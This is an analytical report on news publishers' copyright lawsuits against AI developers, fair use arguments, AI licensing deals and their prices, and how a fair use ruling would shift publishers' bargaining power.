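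Alan Chapell, a technology consultant, went too far when he told Digiday that Turley's statement "likely eviscerates the fair use defense". Turley was describing a business problem, and a chatbot can take a newspaper's readers by giving them facts that the newspaper does not own. A lawyer whom Digiday also interviewed was more accurate in saying that the documents were damaging but did not completely change the case. They make it harder for OpenAI to say that its products leave publishers unharmed. Goldfarb measured the effect so far, but Turley expected it to grow, and the fourth fair use factor also covers potential markets.

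Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science, was the harshest critic. He wrote that people would soon see AI companies' use of their work as an "astonishing theft", and that it might be the biggest theft of labour ever. In his view, a court victory for the companies would make a "complete mockery" of fair use.

Microsoft told the court that Hecht's memos do not represent the company's views. It said he is a research academic who also works at Northwestern University, that he was not a decision-maker, and that his job was to present "divergent and asymmetric perspectives". This is a fair answer to the word "theft", because a company that employs someone to disagree with it should not have to adopt his views, and a scientist's opinion of fair use has no legal weight.

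It is a less complete answer to Hecht's prediction about the industry. He called large models "a product that destroys its supply chain", and Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'* reports that employees foresaw a "doom loop" as AI tools replaced the publishers whose work they had trained on. Kint describes a similar argument from the news plaintiffs, that every AI company benefits if reliable journalism survives, but each would rather let the others pay for it. Whether that is true doesn't depend on Hecht's rank at Microsoft. Judge Stein could consider it when he weighs the public benefits of AI, since a chatbot can't answer questions about the news unless someone reports it.

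### Market dilution

Market dilution appeals to publishers because it avoids the circularity problem. The publisher claims to have lost readers and advertising rather than a licence fee, so the judge can look for the harm without first deciding whether the use required permission.

Judge Chhabria favoured the market dilution theory in *Kadrey* because a language model can produce competing works in enormous numbers, which no earlier copier could do. He thought that well-known authors were unlikely to lose many sales but that news might be more vulnerable. The news plaintiffs quote him on this and describe "pink slime", poor-quality or plagiarised articles on websites that pose as local newspapers. They calculate that generating a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices, or less than a cent each. Their example is Prism News, which they say runs 200 AI-written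 publications with four employees.

Judge Alsup had rejected a similar complaint in *Bartz* before the Justice Department called Judge Chhabria's reasoning "deeply flawed". He compared it to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing works. OpenAI cites *Campbell*, in which the Supreme Court said that a parody may kill demand for the original without causing any harm that copyright recognises. It also cites *NXIVM v. Ross Institute*, a 2004 Second Circuit decision, which held that a judge should consider how the copied expression affects the plaintiff's market, not how the defendant's work as a whole affects it.

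The disagreement is mainly about whether scale matters. OpenAI argues that if a harm does not count when one competitor causes it, it still does not count when there is much more of it. Judge Chhabria thinks competition on this scale could destroy the incentive to write that copyright exists to protect. *NXIVM* makes OpenAI's position the safer one in New York, though the judges in that case were not considering a machine that could write a million articles cheaply.

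Dilution also needs evidence, and the plaintiffs in Judge Chhabria's own case failed on that point. The news plaintiffs' figures show how cheaply someone can fill the web with articles, but not how many readers or advertisers the Times or the Daily News lost as a result. It is also hard to show that the copying caused the dilution. In their October filing, the plaintiffs told Judge Stein that the defendants' own experts admit the models did not need the publishers' articles to generalise, and argued that OpenAI therefore had no good reason to copy them. But if the experts are right, a model trained without those articles could have written much the same pink slime, so copying them did not cause it.

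## What do publishers sell to AI companies, and have deals changed since the brief?

News publishers and AI companies have announced dozens of licensing deals since 2023. Most deals bundle several things, and a ruling that training is fair use would make only some of them unnecessary to buy. Publishers have kept signing deals since the Justice Department filed its brief on 1 September 2026. The new deals seem mainly to cover using news in chatbots' answers, which the brief hardly discusses, and no company involved appears to have cited the brief as a reason for signing.

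### The parts of a licence

In July 2023, the Associated Press sold OpenAI permission to train on its archive back to 1985, according to Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026), a running list of lawsuits and deals. One professor said at the time that the agreement would protect OpenAI if it lost other lawsuits and had to delete training data, because it would still have a large body of reliable text. A final ruling that training is fair use would make that protection unnecessary, because developers would have no legal need to buy permission to train on articles they had obtained lawfully.

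That applies only in the United States. Danish law lets owners opt out of having their work copied for training, and a Danish publishers' group sued OpenAI in February 2026 over training on its members' articles. A developer that operates in many countries may therefore still want permission to train. How much it needs is unclear, since OpenAI has argued in an Indian case that the courts there have no jurisdiction because its servers are elsewhere.

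A licence for future use does not excuse past copying, so a developer may also want a release, the owner's promise not to sue over that copying. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a work, to settle claims over pirated books even after a judge had found its training fair, as Ehsan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*. The settlement was the largest on record for copyright, according to Euronews' *Anthropic to pay €1.3bn in biggest copyright settlement on record* (2026). A win for OpenAI on training would likewise remove only part of its reason to buy a release from the Times, which is also suing over how OpenAI acquired its articles and what ChatGPT repeats. Publishers rarely say whether a news deal includes a release, so outsiders can't tell how much of a reported price is for one.

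Access to an archive is different from permission to train on it. Time, for example, gave OpenAI access to 101 years of its journalism in 2024. A publisher can supply old articles as clean, dated files, including articles behind a paywall and some that were never online. Fair use would not require a publisher to supply these files, so a developer that wanted them would still have to pay. But once a developer has a lawful copy and knows that it may train on it, the publisher can sell that developer only what it has published since, unless their contract requires the developer to delete the files when the contract ends.

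Live articles are easier to sell repeatedly. In January 2025 the French company Mistral signed a multi-year deal with Agence France-Presse for all the agency's text stories in six languages, which Mistral's assistant uses to answer questions. A ruling on training would not settle whether a developer may fetch and copy current articles without paying. The developer might win that argument separately, or fetch an article and report only the facts in it. When CNN sued the AI search company Perplexity in May 2026, after failing to agree on a licence, Perplexity replied, "You can't copyright facts." That is correct, but a chatbot still needs a source for them, so a publisher that can block crawlers can charge for access.

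Publishers often sell the right to display text together with live access. The Washington Post's April 2025 agreement with OpenAI lets ChatGPT show summaries, quotations and links in answer to searches. A ruling on training would not remove the need for display rights where an answer reproduces substantial passages. Short quotations and factual summaries may be lawful without a licence, so OpenAI may have paid the Post for some uses it could have had for free. Even so, some AI companies buy display rights without training rights. Le Monde's May 2025 deal with Perplexity covers answers with links to its articles and excludes training.

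Some publishers also receive technology or services. OpenAI paid for Axios to open four local newsrooms, and Perplexity gave Gannett, the owner of USA Today, access to its search technology. OpenAI also helped Dotdash Meredith, a magazine publisher now called People Inc, with its advertising system. Because these are forms of payment rather than rights, a fair use ruling would not affect them directly. They make prices harder to compare, because a dollar of credit for a developer's own software costs the developer less than a dollar and may be worth less than a dollar to the publisher.

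Training seems to be a shrinking part of what publishers sell to AI companies. In The Media Copilot's interview *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 such deals, explains why training is fading from them. The interview appeared on 24 September, only three weeks after the department filed its brief. A trend across 99 deals must have started well before the filing, so the brief can't explain it.

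### Six deals and their prices

The parties have published very few prices. Most of the figures below come from journalists' unnamed sources, as collected by Press Gazette.

| Buyer and seller | Date | Reported price | Length | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and News Corp | 22 May 2024 | More than $250 million in total | Five years | Articles from US, UK and Australian titles in OpenAI's models and products |
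| Amazon and The New York Times | 29 May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Several years, end date not public | Training; summaries and short excerpts in Alexa and other products |
| Microsoft and People Inc | 4 November 2025 | Payment by use, rates not public | Not public | Articles for Copilot, through a Microsoft marketplace |
| Google and a group including The Guardian, Der Spiegel and The Washington Post | 11 December 2025 | Not public | Not public | Wider display rights, article feeds, AI summaries on Google News pages |
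| Amazon and Reach | 2 March 2026 | Payment by use, rates not public | Not public | Amazon's Nova model and answers from Alexa |
| Meta and News Corp | 4 March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year | At least three years | Archive and new articles from US and UK titles |

News Corp has the largest reported deals. Its OpenAI deal averages about $50 million a year, but The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported in 2024 that the deal's value included credits for OpenAI's technology as well as cash. If Meta pays the maximum, the two contracts would bring in about $100 million a year, or 1.1 per cent of News Corp's revenue of $9.03 billion in the year to June 2026. Both seem to be in force, since chief executive Robert Thomson named OpenAI and Meta as partners when he presented results in November.

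Amazon's payment to the Times equals nearly 1 per cent of the newspaper's 2024 revenue. The contract is more useful than most for judging the value of training rights because it expressly includes them. But no one has reported a separate price for those rights, so we can't tell what Amazon would have paid just to use excerpts in Alexa.

Two figures give a rough idea of the price of training rights alone. In 2024, OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year to train on their articles. In February of that year, Google agreed to pay Reddit around $60 million a year for a deal that let it train on users' posts. Reddit's material differs from a newspaper's in volume and style, so its deal is a poor guide to what a newspaper's articles would sell for. Both figures also predate the 2025 rulings in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, which gave developers more reason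 to think they could train for free.

The Google agreements may not be licences. Google called them a pilot of a "commercial partnership program", which the Financial Times joined in February 2026. Press Gazette says the agreements are believed to involve cash but not licensing, and compares them with Google News Showcase, through which Google has given publishers at least $1 billion since 2020. Many in the industry regard Showcase as a way of buying goodwill. If Google is paying for goodwill here too, a copyright ruling might not change its payments much, and the payments are weak evidence of what news articles are worth to an AI developer.

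Even the uses a deal covers can be unclear. Meta signed seven deals in December 2025, with publishers including CNN, Fox News and People Inc. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) says they let Meta incorporate articles into its language model, Llama, which suggests training. Press Gazette describes them as a source of real-time news for Meta's assistant, which suggests retrieval. The contracts may allow both. A fair use ruling would matter a good deal if the contracts cover training, but very little if they cover only retrieval.

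AI companies also differ in how many publishers they work with. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google news executive, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign about one publisher in each country, usually the largest, while Google signs a handful more. Amazon and Microsoft are trying marketplaces that more publishers could join.

### Payment by use

Most of the early contracts paid a fixed sum. People Inc's chief innovation officer, Jon Roberts, has called its Meta contract a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal". The publisher knows what it will earn, and the buyer can use the articles as much as it likes without paying more. Reach, which owns the Mirror and the Express in Britain, instead agreed that Amazon would pay based on use. Its chief executive, Piers North, told staff that this gave Reach more control and let it see how Amazon was using its articles.

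Use can be measured in several ways, and the choice affects what a publisher earns. Cloudflare's system, announced in July 2025, charges for each page a crawler collects. Cloudflare sits between a website and its visitors, so it receives a crawler's request before the site does. The publisher can let the crawler in, block it or set a price. If the publisher sets a price, Cloudflare answers with a "payment required" message stating the amount. If the crawler is set to pay, it repeats its request with a note accepting the charge. Cloudflare then delivers the page, bills the crawler's owner and pays the publisher.

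Tollbit similarly sends AI crawlers to a separate entrance to the publisher's site, where they can buy pages at a rate the publisher sets.

These tolls depend more on publishers' ability to block crawlers than on copyright. A ruling that training is fair use would not require publishers to open their sites to crawlers, so they could keep charging for entry. But a crawler that disguises itself as an ordinary reader may get in without paying. The toll also covers only the collection of a page, so a developer that buys a page once for a few cents could use it to answer a million questions, unless the terms of sale forbid it.

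Really Simple Licensing, which launched in September 2025, is meant to address the second problem. It is a standard machine-readable format for licence terms, which a site usually publishes through its robots.txt file. A publisher can ask for a fee each time a crawler collects a page or each time a model uses the page in an answer. Publishers can also join a collective to negotiate together. But a developer can ignore a robots.txt file, so to enforce its terms a publisher still needs a barrier like Cloudflare's or a copyright claim that a court will uphold.

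The News/Media Alliance has arranged two optional schemes for its members. Under the first, from March 2025, the AI company ProRata estimates how much each publisher contributed to an answer from its search engine, Gist, and divides half of the answer's revenue accordingly. If a set of answers earned $1,000 and a newspaper supplied a tenth of the material, the newspaper would get $50. The second scheme, with Bria, pays according to how often business customers of a new product use the articles. Bria was still developing that product when the Alliance announced the agreement in 2026. Both schemes charge for answers, so they avoid the main problem with tolls, but publishers will earn little if few people use the products.

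Some larger companies have set up pools of money to share among publishers. Perplexity created a $42.5 million pool in 2025 for publishers in a subscription service attached to its web browser, Comet, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Perplexity said it would divide the money according to how often people visited an outlet's articles through Comet, how often the articles appeared in its AI search results and how often its AI agent used them to complete a task. If it distributed the whole pool and counted every use equally, a publisher with 1 per cent of that activity would get $425,000.

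When an AI company pays publishers from a fixed pool, its total payment doesn't rise with use. If every publisher's articles are used twice as often, each publisher receives the same amount as before, or half as much per use. Under a fixed price per use, its income would double. A publisher can earn more from the pool only by taking a larger share from the others.

Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace also pays publishers by use. Its launch partners were People Inc, the Associated Press and USA Today Co. (formerly Gannett). Copilot was the first buyer, and Microsoft said it wanted to open the marketplace to other AI companies. The marketplace is a little awkward for Microsoft in court, because it shows that the company thinks paying many publishers for their articles is practical. It doesn't show that Microsoft thinks it needs a licence to train AI models, since Copilot also needs current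 articles to answer questions.

More information is available about how these systems work than about what they have paid. Shah gave no payout figure for any of the services he cited in Fortune. Perplexity committed $42.5 million, but that figure doesn't show how much publishers have received. Shah put royalties and licensing payments in the American music industry at just under $20 billion a year and suggested that AI companies could afford to pay news publishers a similar amount. The largest reported news contracts are worth about $50 million a year each, so it would take about 400 of them to reach that total. Shah has shown that AI companies could easily pay publishers, but he hasn't provided evidence that many have chosen to do so.

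### Deals since September 2026

On 30 November, Apple said it would pay news organisations so that its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, could use their reporting in its answers. The publishers include the BBC, The Guardian, The Telegraph, CNN and The Washington Post, according to Thesis9's *Why Is Apple Paying News Publishers for Siri AI?* (2026). Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* (2026) reports that more than 20 organisations, some of them local, received an offer.

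Apple has not disclosed the terms. The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool to Improve its Siri AI* cites two people familiar with the deals, who said Apple would pay publishers from a pool of money according to how much it used their articles. *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers* (Scire, 2026) reports that Apple's stated purpose was to make answers "more timely and accurate", and that its announcement mentions both past and real-time reporting. It sounds like Apple is buying archive access and retrieval. Siri AI also runs on models based on Google's Gemini, so Apple has less need for training rights than a company building its own model from scratch, though the announcement does not rule out training.

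Apple's talks with publishers predate the brief. *Apple Eyes 9-Figure Deals to Pay Publishers for AI Content* (Katz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report about them on 13 August, almost three weeks before the department filed. Apple could have used the brief to push for a lower price in the autumn, but nobody has reported that it did, and the final terms are not available to compare with the nine-figure sums in the August headline. The government's support for training without payment did not persuade Apple to abandon the talks.

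The Associated Press was among Apple's partners. In its *AP news is now available through Siri AI* (2026), chief revenue officer Kristin Heitmann said that technology companies should work with publishers on commercial models that "both protect intellectual property and provide fair compensation". She was speaking about principle and did not mention the lawsuit or the government.

Earlier in November, the agency had made a smaller sale to Anthropic, of data that its chatbot Claude used on the night of the US midterm elections, 3 November. Ehsan, citing Adweek, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had paid a digital news publisher for a licence. In August, media executives had said that Anthropic considered its use of their articles fair and had no plans to license any. Anthropic therefore changed course after the government had endorsed much of its legal position, the opposite of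 what one would expect if the brief were driving its decisions.

The reported reasons for the change are practical. *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, says that some publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawlers to force it to negotiate, which left Claude struggling with questions about current events. Canadian publishers had also sued Anthropic by 2 November, according to a Press Gazette headline that day. The suit could have added pressure, but Anthropic and the agency signed before the election, so their talks may already have been well advanced by 2 November.

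Ehsan says the Anthropic deal covered polling data and that Adweek did not mention results, while IT之家 says it covered live election results. In either case, Anthropic was mostly buying facts, which copyright does not protect. It paid to get them quickly from a source that people trust on election night. A fair use ruling would not have given Anthropic that speed or that source, so publishers can sell this kind of service whatever Judge Stein decides. The deal may be very small, though, as election night comes only every two years and the contract's price and length are secret.

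Condé Nast, which publishes Vogue and The New Yorker, has signed a multi-year deal with Meta. Davies reported it on 30 November, but Roger Lynch, then the chief executive, had told about 5,000 staff about it before he left the company in early November. The two sides could have agreed terms before September, so the deal may not count as a change since the brief.

Davies suggests commercial reasons for it. Meta's new assistant, Muse, passed 10 million American downloads in its first 40 days and arrived in Britain in late November with shops among its partners. David Buttle, who founded and runs the publisher consultancy DJB Strategies, told her that good writing about products and lifestyle could support Meta's shopping features. That explanation fits Condé Nast better than it would fit a newspaper, and it is more convincing than any explanation based on the law of AI training.

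Yahoo became the first buyer of a collective licence for AI, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026), published on 12 November. The payments depend on how much of an article an AI product uses, whether it retrieves or displays the text, and whether it credits the publisher. Using an article only to check a fact may earn the publisher less. The companies have priced these uses separately, and the court is considering a similar separation. None of the reported criteria concerns training.

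The Belgian publisher Mediahuis has reportedly made a secret €40 million deal with Google. White (2026) lists the report in his 21 November newsletter, *Pay Us for Our Content*. If the figure is right, it is large for a European publisher, but without knowing the deal's date, its duration or the uses it covers, we can't tell whether prices have changed since September.

On 13 October, The New York Times, Agence France-Presse and The Economist were among more than 40 new members of Spur, a coalition of publishers that is setting standards for how AI companies use and pay for news, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*. Publishers had reason enough to join even before the government took OpenAI's side. Buttle had already complained to the Reuters Institute that they were too fragmented to influence standards while negotiating with a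 handful of rich companies.

Publishers have signed plenty of new deals since September, but there is no public sign that a publisher or developer has cancelled, renewed or repriced a contract because of the brief. The buyers were Apple, Anthropic, Meta, Yahoo and Google. OpenAI and Microsoft, which the department supported, were not among them. They may be waiting for the ruling, or they may already have deals with most of the publishers they want.

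### What publishers told investors

The results publishers reported in November covered July to September, so only September came after the brief. Fixed fees would not have changed that month, because existing contracts set them. The figures are more useful as a record of how much money was at stake than as evidence of the brief's effect.

People Inc reported $52.7 million in "licensing and other" revenue for the quarter and said Meta and Apple News were significant contributors. Apple News is a news app, separate from the Siri AI deals, so the total isn't all AI income. Still, Meta's flat fee seems large enough for People Inc to mention to shareholders.

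Licensing was already helping News Corp before the brief. Revenue at its News Media division, which includes its Australian newspapers, rose 5 per cent to $574 million in the quarter to June, and the company attributed the increase partly to additional licensing income and the World Cup, according to AdNews' *News Corp posts record results as its pursues 'pilferers'* (2026). In November, Thomson said he was "optimistic that other platforms will choose compensation over confiscation". At the annual meeting, he described the company's approach as "woo and sue", meaning it seeks partnerships with AI companies that respect its rights and takes action against those it accuses of stealing, as Walen (2026) reports in *News Corp Reports Record Revenue, 42% Free Cash Flow Jump*. Walen does not mention the brief in the account of the meeting.

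Thomson has good reason to sound confident, because he is talking to future buyers as well as shareholders. News Corp has not publicly lowered its expectations, but we can't tell from his optimism what developers are saying to the company in private.

Katz (2026) reports in *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* that the New York Times added 420,000 digital subscribers in the third quarter and that its chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, addressed the risks AI poses to the business. The company also recorded about $4 million in costs for its AI lawsuits that quarter. At that rate, the lawsuits would cost about $16 million a year, which the Times can easily afford but few local papers could. That is between two-thirds and four-fifths of what Amazon reportedly pays the Times each year.

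Renewals will be better evidence of the brief's effect than these results, but the largest contracts are not close to ending. Axios's three-year agreement with OpenAI should run until about January 2028. News Corp's contract with Meta lasts until at least March 2029, and its contract with OpenAI until about May 2029. By then the appeals court may well have ruled on training, in which case the parties will negotiate based on its decision rather than the department's opinion.

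## How would a fair use ruling change publishers' bargaining power?

A publisher's bargaining power depends on what it and the AI developer can each do without a deal. The publisher can sue, block the developer's crawlers or sell to someone else. The developer can fight the lawsuit, get its news from another source or do without it. A fair use ruling would mainly change what the lawsuit is worth, so it would affect the prices of some things publishers sell much more than others.

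AI companies have committed $3 billion to news publishers, according to Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*. The group suggests the companies may be paying to avoid an expensive lawsuit, to get material they couldn't otherwise have, or to build products that need a publisher's cooperation. A ruling for OpenAI would reduce the legal risk, but companies that want such material or cooperation would still need to get it from publishers.

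Rob Kelly, who tracks licensing deals, told The Media Copilot that the vast majority of those announced in 2024 included training. By his count, training is now the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 per cent of deals. He counts contracts rather than dollars, so the share of publishers' AI income that depends on training could be higher or lower.

### A model of the price

Suppose a publisher is suing over past training and the developer wants a release, the publisher's promise to drop the claim. Let *p* be the publisher's chance of winning and *L* the award if it wins. If they don't settle, each side would spend *C* on lawyers. The publisher could then expect to gain *pL* − *C*, so it should accept any offer above that. The developer could expect to lose *pL* + *C*, so it should pay anything up to that. If they settle at the midpoint, the legal costs cancel out and the price is *pL*.

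In a hypothetical case where *L* is $100 million, *C* is $5 million and *p* is 0.5, the publisher would accept as little as $45 million and the developer would pay up to $55 million. Splitting the difference gives a settlement of $50 million. If *p* fell to 0.4, the settlement would fall to $40 million.

Suppose the same publisher also sells access to articles behind its paywall. Access is worth $15 million to the developer and costs the publisher $5 million, partly in lost subscriptions. Any price between those figures leaves both better off, and splitting the gain evenly gives a price of $10 million. This price doesn't depend on *p* or *L*, so it stays the same when the publisher's chances in court get worse. The combined price of the two deals falls from $60 million to $50 million, or about 17 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the release alone.

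The drop from 0.5 to 0.4 is not an estimate of the Justice Department brief's effect, because nobody outside the negotiations knows how much the brief changed either side's expectations.

### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that the two sides agree about the publisher's chances of winning. If the publisher thinks its chance is 60 per cent and the developer thinks it is 30 per cent, the publisher wants at least $55 million and the developer will pay at most $35 million, so they go to court. The brief could make a settlement more likely if it persuaded publishers to lower their estimate, or less likely if it only made developers more confident.

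It also assumes that the publisher can afford to sue. A local paper with a $2 million claim, an even chance of winning and $3 million in legal costs would expect to lose $2 million by going to court. The developer knows this, so it doesn't have to offer anything. A small change in *p* hardly matters to such a paper unless it can share the costs with other publishers.

A developer may also have more at stake than *L*. If it loses to one publisher, others will sue, and investors may dislike the uncertainty. Kelly expects OpenAI to settle with the Times before it goes public, and wanting to settle by then would be a reason to pay more than *pL*. But a generous settlement could encourage other publishers to sue, so a developer with many potential opponents may prefer to fight.

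*L* is very uncertain in this case, partly because it depends on how the court counts works. At the ordinary statutory minimum of $750 a work, damages for the news plaintiffs' 10.8 million works would total $8.1 billion if the court counted each article separately and all of them qualified. If the court instead counted each newspaper issue as one work, and each issue held 100 of the articles, the minimum would be $81 million. The counting method could therefore change the price of a release far more than the brief could.

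The access price depends on how easily the developer can replace the publisher. If a rival sells equally useful articles for $8 million, the developer won't pay this publisher more than that, and the price under an even split falls from $10 million to $6.5 million. A news agency reporting the same election as its competitors is more likely to be in this position than a newspaper with a scoop.

### If OpenAI wins on training

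The price of a release would fall sharply but perhaps not to zero, because the publishers could appeal. If they still had a 10 per cent chance of eventually winning, the release in the example would be worth $10 million. After a final defeat, both the release and permission for future training on lawfully obtained articles would be worth nothing.

Publishers that never sued would lose bargaining power too, because developers that signed partly to avoid a lawsuit would no longer need to pay for that protection. EFF puts the market for training-data licences at $2.5 billion, though it considers the training almost certainly fair use. If EFF is right about the law, that market will shrink by the amount buyers pay for legal protection. Buyers would still pay for access, which Sag thinks is what the developing market is mostly about.

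The effect on other publishers would depend on the reason for the decision. If Judge Stein found that the Times and its fellow plaintiffs had not proved market harm, a publisher with better evidence could try again. Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Why AI's legal wins create leverage for journalists* similarly argues that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* show news organisations how to use market harm in lawsuits and licensing talks. That is a fair reading of *Kadrey*, where the judge practically described the evidence he wanted. But if Judge Stein held as a matter of law that lost training fees never count as market harm, better evidence of those fees would not help other publishers in his court.

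### If the publishers win on training

A win for the publishers would raise *p*, but not to 1, because OpenAI could appeal. If they then had an 80 per cent chance of keeping their victory, the release would sell for $80 million. Complete Music Update (2026), a music industry news site, predicts that winning copyright owners could force AI companies into "lucrative licensing deals" for past and future training.

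That is more convincing for past training than for future training. A developer can't undo what it has already copied, but it can leave a newspaper's articles out of the training data for its next model. If leaving them out would make that model worth $3 million less, the developer will pay at most $3 million to include them. When negotiating, a developer could also cite the news plaintiffs' own argument that the models did not need their articles.

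Publishers would have more leverage if they could withhold their work together, because losing all recent journalism would hurt a model much more than losing one title. Antitrust law limits this, so the White House framework's protection for collective negotiation could be valuable to publishers if they win on fair use.

Publishers would also have much more power if the judge ordered the companies to stop using existing models. A developer might pay far more for an archive than it is worth if the alternative were retraining a finished model. But judges don't grant such orders automatically. Under a 2006 Supreme Court ruling on patents, which the Second Circuit has extended to copyright, an owner has to show, among other things, that money would not be an adequate remedy. A publisher that has been offering licences will find this harder to show.

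### If the ruling separates the uses

Judge Stein could find training fair but rule against the companies on retrieval or on some outputs, or leave those questions for a trial. Revera, a law firm, expects the dispute to move to outputs if he accepts the department's separation of training from outputs. In either case, the price of a training release would fall much as it would after a complete win for OpenAI, but publishers would keep a separate claim with its own *p* and *L*. That claim would keep growing for as long as a chatbot fetched their articles without permission.

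A ruling against unlicensed retrieval would also raise the price of access. A developer may think it can fetch an article from the open web for free, so a publisher without a paywall has little to sell. If developers needed permission to fetch the article and repeat it in answers, that publisher could charge too.

Edward Lee, a law professor the department relied on, offers some support for this division. In written answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), he said that real-time scraping of news for AI answers might not be fair use, because it could greatly reduce the market for the reporting.

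The publishers also have better evidence on this point than on training. Their September motions redacted the size of the fall in clicks from Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, but the figure has since become public. *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded click-through rates to Times and Daily News sites that were 83 to 93 per cent lower from Copilot than from ordinary Bing search. Lawful summaries of the facts may explain much of the drop, but appearing in a chatbot's answers is clearly a poor substitute for appearing in search results.

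If the judge sends the whole fair use question to trial, *p* may not change much, but both sides will face higher costs. In the original example, raising *C* from $5 million to $15 million widens the settlement range from $45–55 million to $35–65 million. The midpoint stays at $50 million, but both sides have more reason to settle.

### Claims that survive a loss on training

Lowenstein Sandler warns that, despite the department's position, developers could face claims over pirated sources, text that a model has memorised, and outputs substantially similar to the originals.

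Claims over memorised text may not be worth much by themselves. At the rate that PayAuthors says OpenAI's expert found, a billion chats would contain about 1,200 verbatim outputs. If each reproduced a different registered article, damages would total $900,000 at the ordinary minimum and $180 million at the maximum for wilful infringement, which is $150,000 a work. The plaintiffs dispute how rare the copying is, and close summaries would add to the total if they used enough of an article's wording. Revera advises copyright owners to keep the prompts and the model's responses and to compare those responses with the originals. A publisher that has done this can present a developer with a specific claim.

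Paywalls give publishers a claim that depends less on fair use. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to a work, and the Second Circuit held in *Universal v. Corley* (2001) that this prohibition does not depend on how someone later uses the work. A developer could therefore win on training and still owe damages for bypassing a paywall. The experts Abu-Fadel summarises thought a Times victory on paywall circumvention would strengthen other publishers in licensing talks. But the paywall must actually control access. Some newspaper sites send the whole article to the reader's browser and then cover it with a request to subscribe, and a developer could argue that this is closer to a robots.txt request than to an access control.

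A publisher can forbid AI training in its website's terms of use, but those terms may not hold up in court. When the lyrics site Genius sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms, the Second Circuit ruled in 2022 that copyright law displaced the contract claim. The decision is not binding precedent, but it's a bad sign for a publisher relying on terms that a crawler's owner never signed. A negotiated contract, in which the developer promises to pay for access, is much safer.

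European law also puts pressure on AI companies. The European Union has no general fair use rule. Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large amounts of material, unless the owner has reserved that right. For online articles, the owner must do this in a machine-readable form. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs.

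Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, emphasises that the AI Act's copyright duties apply to models sold in the EU wherever they were trained. Recital 106 states this most clearly, but it is part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which guides courts and is not binding. The European Commission enforces these duties, so a publisher can complain about a breach but can't collect the fine. Publishers can also bring ordinary copyright claims in national courts. Revera cites *GEMA v. Suno*, a German music-rights society's case against an AI music company, as evidence that a European court may not accept training that was lawful in the United States.

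The opt-out gives a publisher the most bargaining power against a developer that wants to sell one model everywhere. That developer must either respect the opt-out in all its training or accept some legal risk in Europe. But it can respect the opt-out by leaving the publisher's articles out. Like a win in New York, the opt-out therefore gives the publisher a right to refuse that is worth only as much as its articles add to the model.

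### The Anthropic settlement

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is the best evidence that a claim about how a company acquired works can be worth money even after a claim about training on them has failed. Anthropic won on training in June 2025 but still faced a damages trial that December for keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a central library, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). It agreed in August 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, and a different judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

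In exchange for the settlement money, authors and publishers gave up only their claims over Anthropic's past copying of listed books, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). They kept any claims over Claude's outputs and over anything the company did from 25 August 2025. The settlement did not give Anthropic permission to train on their books in future.

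The settlement covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, four times the ordinary minimum. The court called the authors' case on the downloading strong but said success at trial was not assured. If their chance was 75 per cent, the model implies that both sides expected an award of about $2 billion, or $4,100 a work. At the legal maximum of $150,000 a work, damages for the listed books would have been about $72 billion, and Reuters put the potential damages in the hundreds of billions. A publisher that uses the legal maximum as *L* in the formula will therefore expect far too much.

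Book publishers did well out of the Anthropic settlement. They split each payment equally with the author if the publishing contract is still in force, and Bloomsbury expects about $21 million for its 14,087 titles, before deductions, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Walter wrote in September that Anthropic had finished paying, but Writer Beware reports that the company's instalments run until September 2027 and that several appeals could delay the payouts.

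Anthropic had already won its fair use defence on training when it announced the settlement. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Settlement Has Historic Implications* (2025) therefore drew too broad a lesson when it suggested that the company might have lacked confidence in that defence and that power was shifting towards content owners. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Settlement Unlikely to Spur Wave of AI Copyright Deals* gave a more plausible explanation, that the company didn't think it could win on piracy.

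News publishers can't assume they would get similar terms. Walter notes that the Times does not allege the kind of downloading from known pirate sites that was at issue in *Bartz*. If OpenAI copied a page that anyone could open, the publisher would find it hard to identify a lost sale. The settlement also covered only books registered with the Copyright Office in time, and US law generally requires timely registration for statutory damages. A small newspaper that never registered its articles would have to prove its actual losses.

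Anthropic could also end almost the whole dispute with one payment, because the authors were suing as a class. Owners of only 1,802 works validly opted out by the deadline. OpenAI faces a dozen consolidated cases with different claims, and only some of them are proposed class actions. One expert told Bloomberg Law that this puts OpenAI in "the hardest position to strike settlements". If a single publisher settled, OpenAI would be released from that publisher's claims but would still face the rest of the litigation.

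### The limits of blocking

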